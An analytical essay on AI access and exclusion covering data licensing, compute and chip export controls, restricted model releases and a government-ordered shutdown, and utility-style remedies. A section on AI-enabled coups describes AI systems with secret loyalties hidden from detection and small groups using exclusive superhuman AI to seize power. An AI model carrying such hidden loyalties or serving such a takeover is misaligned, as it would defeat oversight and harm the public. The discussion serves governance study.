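Suppose a news archive is worth 10 to a large developer and 4 to each of three small ones when all of them can use it. If the publisher charges each developer 4, it earns 16. Now suppose the large developer would gain another 8 if its competitors couldn't use the archive. It would pay up to 18 for an exclusive licence, so the publisher could earn 2 more by selling to it alone. The developers as a group would get 18 from the archive instead of 22, and their customers would have less choice.

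The publisher's extra money comes from weakening the small developers, as it did when an incumbent bought a scarce input to keep out an entrant. The archive already exists, so the publisher doesn't need that money to produce it. Exclusivity is easier to defend when one developer commissions a dataset and pays for it in advance, since the developer might not do so if competitors could use the data at once.

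An open price can still exclude people if it is too high. At a price of 10, only the large developer in the example would buy, and the publisher would earn less than it does at 4. Charging by use would help small developers more than a single large fee. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that exclusionary licences stall competition and that access to data should be non-discriminatory, but it doesn't document a case of a licence doing so.

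In practice, a small site can't negotiate with every developer, and robots.txt gives it no way to name a price. *terms.txt* calls robots.txt "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". In Lawenda's data, 20% to 42% of the sites that opted out by naming crawlers, depending on the country, named only one operator's crawlers. Some may have had a reason to single out that operator, but because robots.txt can only admit or refuse crawlers, other developers can't tell from it whether they could have paid for access.

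## Can shutting people out of compute or models be justified by safety?

Governments and AI companies have argued for restricting access to chips and models because some users could do serious harm with them, for example by attacking computer networks. This argument applies even when there is spare capacity, just as a pharmacist restricts dangerous drugs that are in stock. The test used for the shared cluster would therefore always class such a refusal as exclusion. Whether the refusal is justified depends on how much harm it prevents and how much power it gives to whoever refuses.

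### Why regulators might start with chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to regulate. Nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy a published dataset, and the most advanced models need tens of thousands of chips. The argument depends on four properties of compute.

| Property | Example | What it permits | Main limit |
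|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts | Finding the sites where developers could train large models | Finding a site doesn't reveal what its chips are doing |
| Excludability | Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user | Refusing compute, or withdrawing it from someone who breaks the rules | People can still run a model they have already copied |
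| Quantifiability | Regulators can count chips and the operations they perform | Setting thresholds that exempt small users | Thresholds go out of date as training becomes more efficient |
| Concentrated supply | One company makes the most advanced lithography machines | Enforcing rules at a few companies | Excluded countries have more reason to build their own supply chain |

Some uses of these properties, such as requiring cloud providers to report their largest customers, need only paperwork. Others are speculative. A chip could carry a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop when the licence expires. A very large training run could also require cryptographic signatures from several parties, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorized person to unlock them.

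A threshold can spare most developers. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump later repealed, applied some of its requirements to models trained with $10^{26}$ operations. If a chip can perform $R$ operations a second and achieves a fraction $u$ of that in practice, a training run of $C$ operations takes

$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{C}{3600\,u\,R}$$

By Sastry and colleagues' figures for the H100 ($R = 9.9 \times 10^{14}$, $u = 0.3$ and a price of $5.60 an hour), $10^{26}$ operations take about 94 million chip-hours and cost roughly $520 million. No university laboratory or small start-up spends that much on one model. But if better methods halved the compute needed each year to reach the same ability, the cost would fall to about $16 million in five years. Controls on compute can therefore delay the spread of a given ability but probably can't stop it.

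Later evidence supports that caution. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The run took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published the same year, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work well.

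Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, another scarce input that states track and restrict. The comparison no longer holds once a developer publishes a model's weights, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints.

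### Export controls on chips

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has revised the rules several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing applications by default for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing them case by case. Among other conditions, the exporter had to certify that the sales wouldn't delay orders from American customers.

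Unlike the rest of the policy, that condition rations chips by giving American buyers priority. Rationing may be reasonable in a shortage, but it needs an economic justification rather than a security one, because a chip that would be dangerous in a Chinese laboratory is just as dangerous when no American buyer is waiting for one.

Buyers also get around the controls. Sastry and colleagues describe them smuggling chips, using types the rules didn't cover, and renting controlled chips through the cloud. In June 2026, ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* discussed two more gaps, involving overseas subsidiaries and foundries. Officials had apparently rushed to fix the first on a Sunday, but the second remained wide open. A concentrated supply chain makes enforcement easier, but officials still have to find out who ends up using the chips.

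### A strong model for a few dozen users

Developers can restrict access without a government order. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that reportedly found security flaws in widely used software that human researchers had missed for decades. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, Anthropic judged it too dangerous for public release and let only a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government test it, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

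Glasswing has a good justification for exclusion, because defenders get a head start on repairing their software only if attackers don't get the same tool at the same time. The justification weakens as defenders finish their repairs or attackers obtain similar models, so it supports a temporary restriction.

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, to the public. Ghaffary and Eastland explain in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Fable 5 would not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic routed to a different model. This approach excludes uses instead of people, so legitimate users keep most of the model's abilities, but it works only if users can't easily get around the safeguards.

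Restricted release also affects competition. A security company outside Glasswing had to compete with companies that had Mythos, and a developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it in its own work. But Anthropic's partners included Google, one of its main competitors, which counts against the idea that Anthropic chose partners to hold rivals back. The partners were still authorized users in Schlager and Ostrom's sense, since Anthropic decided who else could join.

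### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On Friday, 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the administration. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered its own foreign employees, and the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

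The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. The episode also showed that governments can exclude people from a model without controlling chips, provided the developer hasn't released the weights and runs the model on machines it can switch off.

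On 26 June the Commerce Department let organizations on a trusted list use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organizations.

Whether the order made anyone safer depends on what attackers could have done without Fable 5. Suppose they would do damage $H$ a month with the model, and could do a fraction $q$ of that damage anyway with other tools. If legitimate users lose $B$ a month without the model, a shutdown is worthwhile only if

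$$(1-q)H > B$$

With $H$ at $100 million and $B$ at $40 million, the shutdown is worthwhile if $q$ is below 60%. Anthropic said other public models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, which would put $q$ close to 100%. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported that view in an open letter. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* cites the security executive Katie Moussouris, who thought the information Fable 5 had revealed was much more useful to defenders than to attackers.

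The government may have had secret evidence. A senior official, speaking anonymously to Politico, said the administration had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. But the public evidence favours Anthropic's account, and officials haven't published anything that would support a different value of $q$.

The formula also implies that exclusion for safety works best when the people shut out have no substitute. This is awkward because those people then depend on whoever can let them in, which is when Cohen's point about ownership applies most strongly.

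### When the power to exclude is the danger

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this dependence could help a small group seize a country. Coups have usually needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the state running, and some have failed because those people refused. Advanced AI could do much of that work instead.

The three describe several ways this could happen. Leaders could deploy AI systems loyal only to them, or someone could build in a secret loyalty that others fail to detect. A few executives or officials could also have exclusive access to systems that surpass human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, which would give them the equivalent of a huge expert staff while their opponents had nothing comparable. Their proposed remedies include audits, rules on legitimate use, and sharing powerful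 capabilities with several independent bodies that can check one another. These remedies don't require publishing every model.

*Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* applies the argument to Glasswing. If a model lets a smaller group disrupt important infrastructure, a coup needs fewer participants, and a well-timed, targeted attack might be enough without overwhelming force. This is a real concern about a model with Mythos's abilities, but Glasswing is weak evidence for it. Dozens of organizations had access, including competitors, and their purpose was to make infrastructure harder to attack. The argument applies much better to a stronger model that only one developer's leaders or one government can use.

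The coup argument is a forecast, and it assumes that the group's lead lasts long enough to exploit. Exclusive access can cause harm well before a coup. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that an administration working in secret could classify one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. These examples are hypothetical, but neither would require an AI capable of running a state.

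Spreading control over several bodies reduces the danger of abuse but can also hold up useful work. Requiring several parties to approve training runs would stop one developer from acting alone, though Sastry and colleagues note that it would also give every party a veto over potential advances. A regulator, an auditor and an international body could each block a useful model, much as several agencies kept Moscow's shops empty.

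### Do safety rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Critics also suspect that leading AI companies support safety rules because smaller competitors would struggle to meet them. In October 2026, the Trump administration called this "moat-digging". A moat is a lasting barrier that protects a business from rivals.

The suspicion has a sound basis in economics. Salop and Scheffman showed that a compulsory standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. A $20 million safety review would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million.

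Whether a rule has this effect depends on its design. A rule that applies only above $10^{26}$ operations mainly burdens companies that can already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. It could still hinder a challenger growing towards that size, but it would not affect most small developers. A rule that covered models of any size would be much more likely to have this effect.

The events of June don't fit it well. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's chief executive published an open letter calling for more regulation of powerful models shortly before the government restricted two of Anthropic's own. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said government vetting of early users shouldn't become the long-term norm. The administration approved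 a broad launch in July.

Secret rules may protect incumbents more than published ones do. Anthropic got Fable 5 back after a co-founder and other executives negotiated with the Commerce Secretary. A ten-person start-up would struggle to get such a meeting and might run out of money while waiting. The administration's practice of deciding case by case therefore favours large, well-connected companies.

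### Who decides, and who can object?

The restrictions on chips and models differ in how far outsiders can check them.

| Restriction | Who decides | Published criteria | Way to object | Does the decider compete with those excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Commerce Department | Yes, including technical limits on chips | Mainly appeals within the department | No |
| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | None | Private negotiation | No, though Amazon, which reported the flaw, sells its own AI models |
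| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI, at the government's request | None | No public procedure | OpenAI competes with some of them |
| Mythos before the June order | Anthropic | A general defensive purpose | At Anthropic's discretion | Anthropic competes with some of them |

Amazon's role shows why the last column needs care. Amazon develops its own models, but it has also invested billions in Anthropic, so the shutdown threatened that investment. A company with mixed interests can still report a real flaw, but an independent body should check the report before anyone loses access. No public evidence shows that one did so in June.

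The legal basis is uncertain too. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) observes that export controls regulate transfers across borders, but a model's weights can stay in the United States while people abroad use it through the cloud. It isn't settled when such use counts as an export.

An executive order of 2 June had set up a separate, voluntary system for reviewing new models before release. A classified test determines which models the system covers, and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision. Secrecy has a purpose, since adversaries could learn from the test which attacks the government can detect. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that developers can do little to challenge a decision when the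 record is classified and the order defines no standard. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed it without statutory authority, which the order doesn't invoke. But a company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's model may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request. The Center for American Progress therefore calls the arrangement licensing in practice, although it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

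The Atlantic Council proposes safeguards. The Commerce Department would publish which abilities trigger a review, what level of danger counts as an emergency, what notice a company gets and how to appeal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already tests models, would have to make a written finding before the department could restrict one. Within 48 hours, Congress would receive the finding of broad, ongoing harm. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

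The June restriction on Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so the expiry date wouldn't have shortened it. The written finding would have mattered more, because officials would have had to explain what Fable 5 added to the tools attackers already had. Some details could stay secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold for compute or capability, so developers at least know whether the government is reviewing them.

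### Rules that also bind the excluder

Törbel's villagers kept outsiders' animals off the alp and also limited their own cows. Safety restrictions on models often limit outsiders but not the developer. Withholding a dangerous model from the public reduces misuse by outsiders, but Sastry and colleagues warn that models can also cause severe harm when only the developer uses them, for instance if security is lax and a model can reach the company's private code. A rule on testing and internal use would address that danger and would also constrain the developer.

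A common standard would also have suited the Fable 5 problem. If several public models could perform the same cyberattacks, shutting down one left the others available. Requiring every model with that ability to resist the same attempts to bypass safeguards would protect more people without singling out a company. It wouldn't replace Glasswing, which helps by giving defenders the model first.

Common rules matter most for proposals to slow AI development, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors that don't. But companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

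Similar public statements by leaders are weak evidence of an agreement, since each might hold that opinion independently. An actual pact to delay products would be more serious because it could harm buyers as a monopoly does, and a safety motive might not justify it legally. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves because they feared it would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that companies can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

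Sharing information about risks is easier to defend than agreeing to release less, but antitrust officials are watching both. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted a strong American AI industry without unlawful "information-sharing and collaboration". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has said safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

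A law that set the same limits for every developer would make a private pact unnecessary. Companies may generally lobby together for such a law without breaking American antitrust rules, and legislators could hear from the competitors and customers it would affect. But an American law wouldn't bind developers that operate entirely abroad, and RANE warns that limits on American models could help Chinese competitors develop and sell theirs. The risk of helping competitors abroad is a stronger objection to slowing every model than to requiring basic security, which many customers would want anyway.

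## Which rules would open access without ruining the resource or the incentive to build it?

When a company controls an input that its rivals can't replace and has no good safety reason for refusing to supply them, a government can order it to serve everyone on equal terms or stop it from competing with its customers. The government can also provide public capacity or help users run a shared supply themselves.

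| Remedy | Effect on the owner's power to exclude | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Duty not to discriminate | Limits whom the owner may refuse or disadvantage | The owner's motive to favour itself, and any shortage |
| Separation | Removes the motive to use the power against competitors | The power to refuse or overcharge everyone, and any shortage |
| Public compute | None | Every private owner's right to refuse |
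| Governance by users | Gives users control over the capacity they hold | Everyone else's control over the rest |

### How American utilities came to carry their rivals' power

Most American utilities used to own both power stations and the surrounding transmission lines. *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in U.S. Electricity Generation* (Cicala, 2017) explains that they could shut independent producers out of wider markets by denying them use of those lines.

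In April 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) set out to end this with *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-Discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities*, better known as Order 888. Each utility had to publish a tariff, meaning a list of prices and terms, and use it for its own new wholesale trades, so any harsh terms would also apply to the utility itself. It had to state separate prices for generation and transmission. It also had to look up spare capacity on the same electronic network as its customers, and keep the staff who ran the lines apart from those who sold power.

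The order also had a reciprocity clause, which let utilities outside FERC's authority use other companies' lines under the tariff only if they opened their own.

The tariff still left a large gap because it didn't cover power that a utility delivered to its own retail customers. That kept more than 60% of demand under various state rules, according to *Whither Order No. 888?* (Moot, 2005). John Moot was a lawyer who had represented the utility Entergy and then became FERC's general counsel.

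FERC expected the order to save $3.8 billion to $5.4 billion a year. By 1999 it had concluded that requiring equal terms was not enough, because utilities still had a motive to favour their own plants and enough discretion to do so. Moot replied that nobody had measured how often they did this. Independent companies had added about 17,000 megawatts of generating capacity on Entergy's system in roughly five years, and FERC's audits of several utilities had found errors and lapses but no rampant discrimination. Moot's past work for Entergy is a reason for caution, but the new power stations would be hard to explain if the order had failed completely.

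### A neutrality rule for AI models

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a similar duty for companies that sell access to AI models. Its draft American law would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability, usage limits and access to new versions. The provider's own applications and the companies it has invested in would count as customers.

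The draft would also ban a provider from favouring its affiliates when compute is scarce, charging customers for switching to another model, or using a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. The provider would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing and prioritizing customers. It could still sell faster service at a higher price, provided the tiers didn't discriminate unreasonably.

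Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That depends on the meaning of "similarly situated", which the draft doesn't define. Anthropic could have argued that a customer about to join OpenAI was in a different position from its other customers.

Equal prices also protect rivals less than they seem to, because whatever a provider charges its own assistant stays in the company. Suppose the provider charges everyone 6 for a unit of service that costs it 2. The assistant's true cost is still 2, so it can charge prices that a rival paying 6 can't match. Utilities had to submit their transmission rates to FERC, whereas the neutrality draft sets no ceiling on prices.

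The draft also sets no minimum company size. It would cover a start-up with ten customers as well as Anthropic, which received 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, according to an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor. A threshold like the one in the EU's Digital Markets Act would limit the burden to companies whose refusals can do real damage.

The security exception needs redrafting too. Under its current wording, the law doesn't require providers to protect against malicious activity, but the exception was evidently meant to let them refuse access in order to prevent such activity. The ban covers only "unreasonable" discrimination, so a court would probably allow such refusals anyway.

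Under this rule, a provider could still refuse to sell access to any outsider. The rule wouldn't add any chips either, so customers could have equal rights to a service that is too slow for all of them.

### Taking away the motive

When FERC was drafting Order 888, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission suggested that utilities keep ownership of their lines but let an independent body operate them. FERC encouraged this but didn't require it, and it rejected a forced break-up of the utilities as more intrusive and potentially more costly. After 1999 it pressed utilities harder to hand over control. Utilities in many regions did so, but those in the Southeast, Northwest and Southwest resisted. Power Magazine recounts that a 2002–2003 plan to require independent operation everywhere failed because it was complex and because utilities and state governments opposed it.

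By 2012, 60 of the 98 areas that Cicala studied had given control to an independent operator, which held auctions to decide which plants would run. Cicala predicted how plants would have run without the auctions and compared areas that switched with those that did not. The auctions cut production costs by about $3 billion a year. Roughly two-thirds of the savings came from running expensive plants less, and the rest from more trade between areas. Mansur and White (2008), in *Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets*, likewise found that when a large eastern region switched in 2004, the gains far exceeded the cost of switching.

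MacKay and Mercadal (2022) compared electric utilities in states that deregulated with similar ones in states that didn't. Generating costs fell in the deregulated states, but customers paid higher prices. The gap between the retail price and the marginal cost of generation widened by $15 per megawatt-hour between 2000 and 2016, equal to 19% of the 1999 price. Many utilities had kept ties to their former plants through contracts and parent companies, and the effect on prices was much larger once those ties ended.

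None of these studies isolates the effect of Order 888, since they measure auctions or state deregulation. But they suggest that opening a bottleneck can make production cheaper while the remaining sellers keep the savings. Separation can also raise prices by itself, as splitting the tickets between two sellers did in the car park example.

In AI, full separation could bar a model developer from selling its own coding tool, or a cloud provider from owning part of a developer. A cloud provider with no stake in any developer would have no partner to protect by refusing to serve that partner's rivals. But if separate companies sold the model and the tool, and both had market power, customers could end up paying two profit margins instead of one. The case for separation is therefore strongest where a company keeps degrading its rivals' service in ways that auditors can't prove.

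### Public machines

Governments can also provide another source of compute. Users of public programmes usually apply for machine time and pay little or nothing for it.

| Programme | Who it serves | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource pilot, United States | Researchers, teachers, students, non-profits and small businesses | About 5,000 Nvidia H100s in mid-2025 |
| EuroHPC, European Union | Researchers and public bodies, and companies that agree to publish their results | About €7 billion for 2021–2027 |
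| AI Research Resource, United Kingdom | Mainly researchers | 5,448 Nvidia chips in its Isambard-AI machine |

The American and European figures come from Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*. They think the American pilot is probably too small even for the country's researchers. The Colossus 1 data centre, which Anthropic leased from SpaceX, has about 44 times as many chips as the pilot. EuroHPC's budget averages €1 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX each month.

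Eligibility rules don't show who actually gets computing time. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute based partly on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, found that most programmes mainly serve research communities. Programmes would need to publish applications, awards and actual use by type of institution to show whether small universities and new companies get a fair chance.

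Some access conditions exclude people by design. EuroHPC doesn't charge for its machines, but it requires users to publish their results, which excludes a start-up that needs to keep them secret. The rule is still defensible, because taxpayers pay for the research and get to see the results.

Public compute can also strengthen the companies whose power it is supposed to offset. Microsoft and Nvidia donated part of the American pilot's resources, including cloud credits, and could stop donating. India subsidizes some users with vouchers for commercial services. Davies and Vipra warn that such schemes may simply subsidize incumbents, and recommend combining public compute with measures against market concentration.

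During a shortage, a government that buys 5,000 chips for researchers leaves fewer for other buyers, at least until factories expand. But the researchers who get access can fall back on a public machine, so they have less reason to accept a private provider's terms.

### Putting users in charge

Garrido-Merchán sorts shared AI projects by the resource their members hold in common and by which of Ostrom's eight principles they apply. In this taxonomy, a project is a commons if its members make the decisions together. A data cooperative can qualify, for example, if the people who supply the data control its use.

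One of the taxonomy's cases is BigScience, a research collaboration that trained the openly licensed language model BLOOM. More than 1,000 researchers took part in 2021 and 2022, using time on a French public supercomputer. The table applies Ostrom's principles to BigScience.

| Principle | How BigScience measures up |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Partly: the project had a fixed grant of machine time, but membership was loose |
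| Benefits in line with contributions | No: people who did no work can use the model too |
| Users can change the rules | Yes: participants chose the data and the languages |
| Monitoring | Good during training, very limited after release |
| Graduated penalties | No: the licence forbids some uses but has no scale of penalties |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Informal, among the participants |
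| Freedom to organize | Yes: the public funders let the researchers run the project |
| Smaller groups within larger ones | Yes: specialized working groups within one project |

Free-riding matters little for BLOOM, because downloading the model doesn't use it up. Penalties for misuse matter more, because nobody can take back a copy from someone who misuses it.

The main weakness is that the researchers decided what to train but did not own the scarce resource, the supercomputer, and could not renew their own grant. On Schlager and Ostrom's scale they were authorized users of the machine, however democratically they ran the project. A cooperative that bought its own chips would control them, but its members would need a lot of money and would probably keep outsiders off the machines.

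### Would anyone build what they have to share?

The main objection to forced sharing is that companies build to get ahead of their rivals. Suppose a company can spend 100 to build a cluster that will provide 100 units of compute over its life. If the company uses all of them in its own products, each unit earns 1.30, but there is a 20% chance that demand never appears and the cluster earns nothing. The expected return is 104, so the company builds.

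Now suppose a law requires the company to offer half of the units to rivals at 1.00, their cost to build. A successful cluster then earns 115 and the expected return falls to 92, so the company doesn't build and the rivals get no units.

If $s$ is the share it must offer, $p$ the price rivals pay, $v$ what a unit earns in the owner's products, $q$ the chance of success and $c$ the cost per unit, the company builds only if

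$$q\,[(1-s)v + sp] \geq c$$

With these numbers, $p$ must be at least 1.20.

| Rule | Return if the cluster succeeds | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Owner keeps everything | 130 | 104 |
| Half goes to rivals at 1.00 | 115 | 92 |
| Half goes to rivals at 1.20 | 125 | 100 |
| Half goes to rivals at 1.00, but only in the last of five years | 127 | 101.6 |

A regulated price can therefore answer the objection, but only if it covers the risk of failure as well as the cost of construction and chips. A regulator who looks only at clusters that succeeded will set the price too low. The example also makes sharing look easier than it may be, because it ignores the customers that rivals' products might take from the owner. If that loss reduced the owner's earnings to 1.20 a unit, the access price would have to rise to 1.30.

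Limiting how long the builder keeps priority also works, but in this example the company needs priority for four of the cluster's five years. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a head start long enough to reward the builder may leave rivals with old machines. Time limits suit power lines and buildings better because they hold their value longer.

The remaining reply is to apply the duty only to capacity the owner has already opened to outsiders, as the Commission did with WhatsApp. An owner that chose to sell access presumably expected to profit from it. The neutrality proposal similarly targets providers that already sell access to outside developers. Like the WhatsApp order, it could discourage companies from opening their next service unless they can still change prices and limits for everyone.

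FERC's Order 888 protected past investment in another way, by letting utilities seek compensation for certain costs they had taken on to serve wholesale customers who could now leave, if the contracts dated from July 1994 or earlier. This made the change fairer to utilities, but it's a poor guide to new AI data centres, whose owners have no regulated income to fall back on. The surge of new power stations also came from the grid's users, who invested more once they could reach customers. It doesn't establish that the owners of the lines invested more too.

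*Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), objects more broadly that imposing duties early could distort innovation while new AI companies are still entering and raising money, though it accepts that waiting too long can let harmful conduct take hold. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a lead of a few months can still do lasting damage to companies that depend on the leading model. Both points favour a duty that applies only while a company holds a strong position and lapses when customers have good alternatives.

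### Prices, proof and full machines

The regulator in the example knew what a unit cost. In practice, a developer may spend a billion dollars training a model that serves both its own assistant and thousands of outside customers, and accounting alone can't settle how much of that cost to assign to each. A regulator can check whether the company's own application would make a profit if it paid the price rivals pay. If it wouldn't, the price is probably too high for an equally efficient rival to survive.

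Degraded service is harder to prove than a high price. Order 888 required each utility to describe how it calculated spare capacity, but didn't specify a method. Moot describes how Entergy adopted several increasingly sophisticated methods in a few years, and generators eventually accused it of using them to shut out competitors. Because the two sides were often arguing about what the rule should be, Moot doubted that bigger fines would help. He recommended clearer rules, and more disclosure wherever a rule had to stay vague. FERC reformed the tariff in 2007, after a consultation that drew more than 4,000 pages of comments.

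An AI provider could degrade service unnoticed even more easily, but the published service policies that the neutrality draft requires would at least give auditors a standard to test against.

The worst disputes arise when no spare capacity is left. Utilities reserved some of their lines' import capacity in case a large plant failed and their own customers faced a blackout. Competitors asked why they had to book space on the lines when the utility could set it aside for itself. FERC first ruled that utilities had to follow the same procedure as everyone else, then said it took no position on whether they could keep such reserves. According to Moot, independent operators struggled with the same problem, although they had no reason to favour anyone.

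An AI company could make the utilities' argument about its chatbot, which may need spare chips for a sudden rush of users. The neutrality draft forbids the company from favouring its affiliates in a shortage but doesn't set an order of priority. A better rule would let the company declare in advance how much capacity it is reserving for itself and allocate the rest through a published queue, where the company's own extra requests would wait with everyone else's. The company would know how much of a cluster it could keep before building it, and an auditor could check the reserve against the machines' usage logs.
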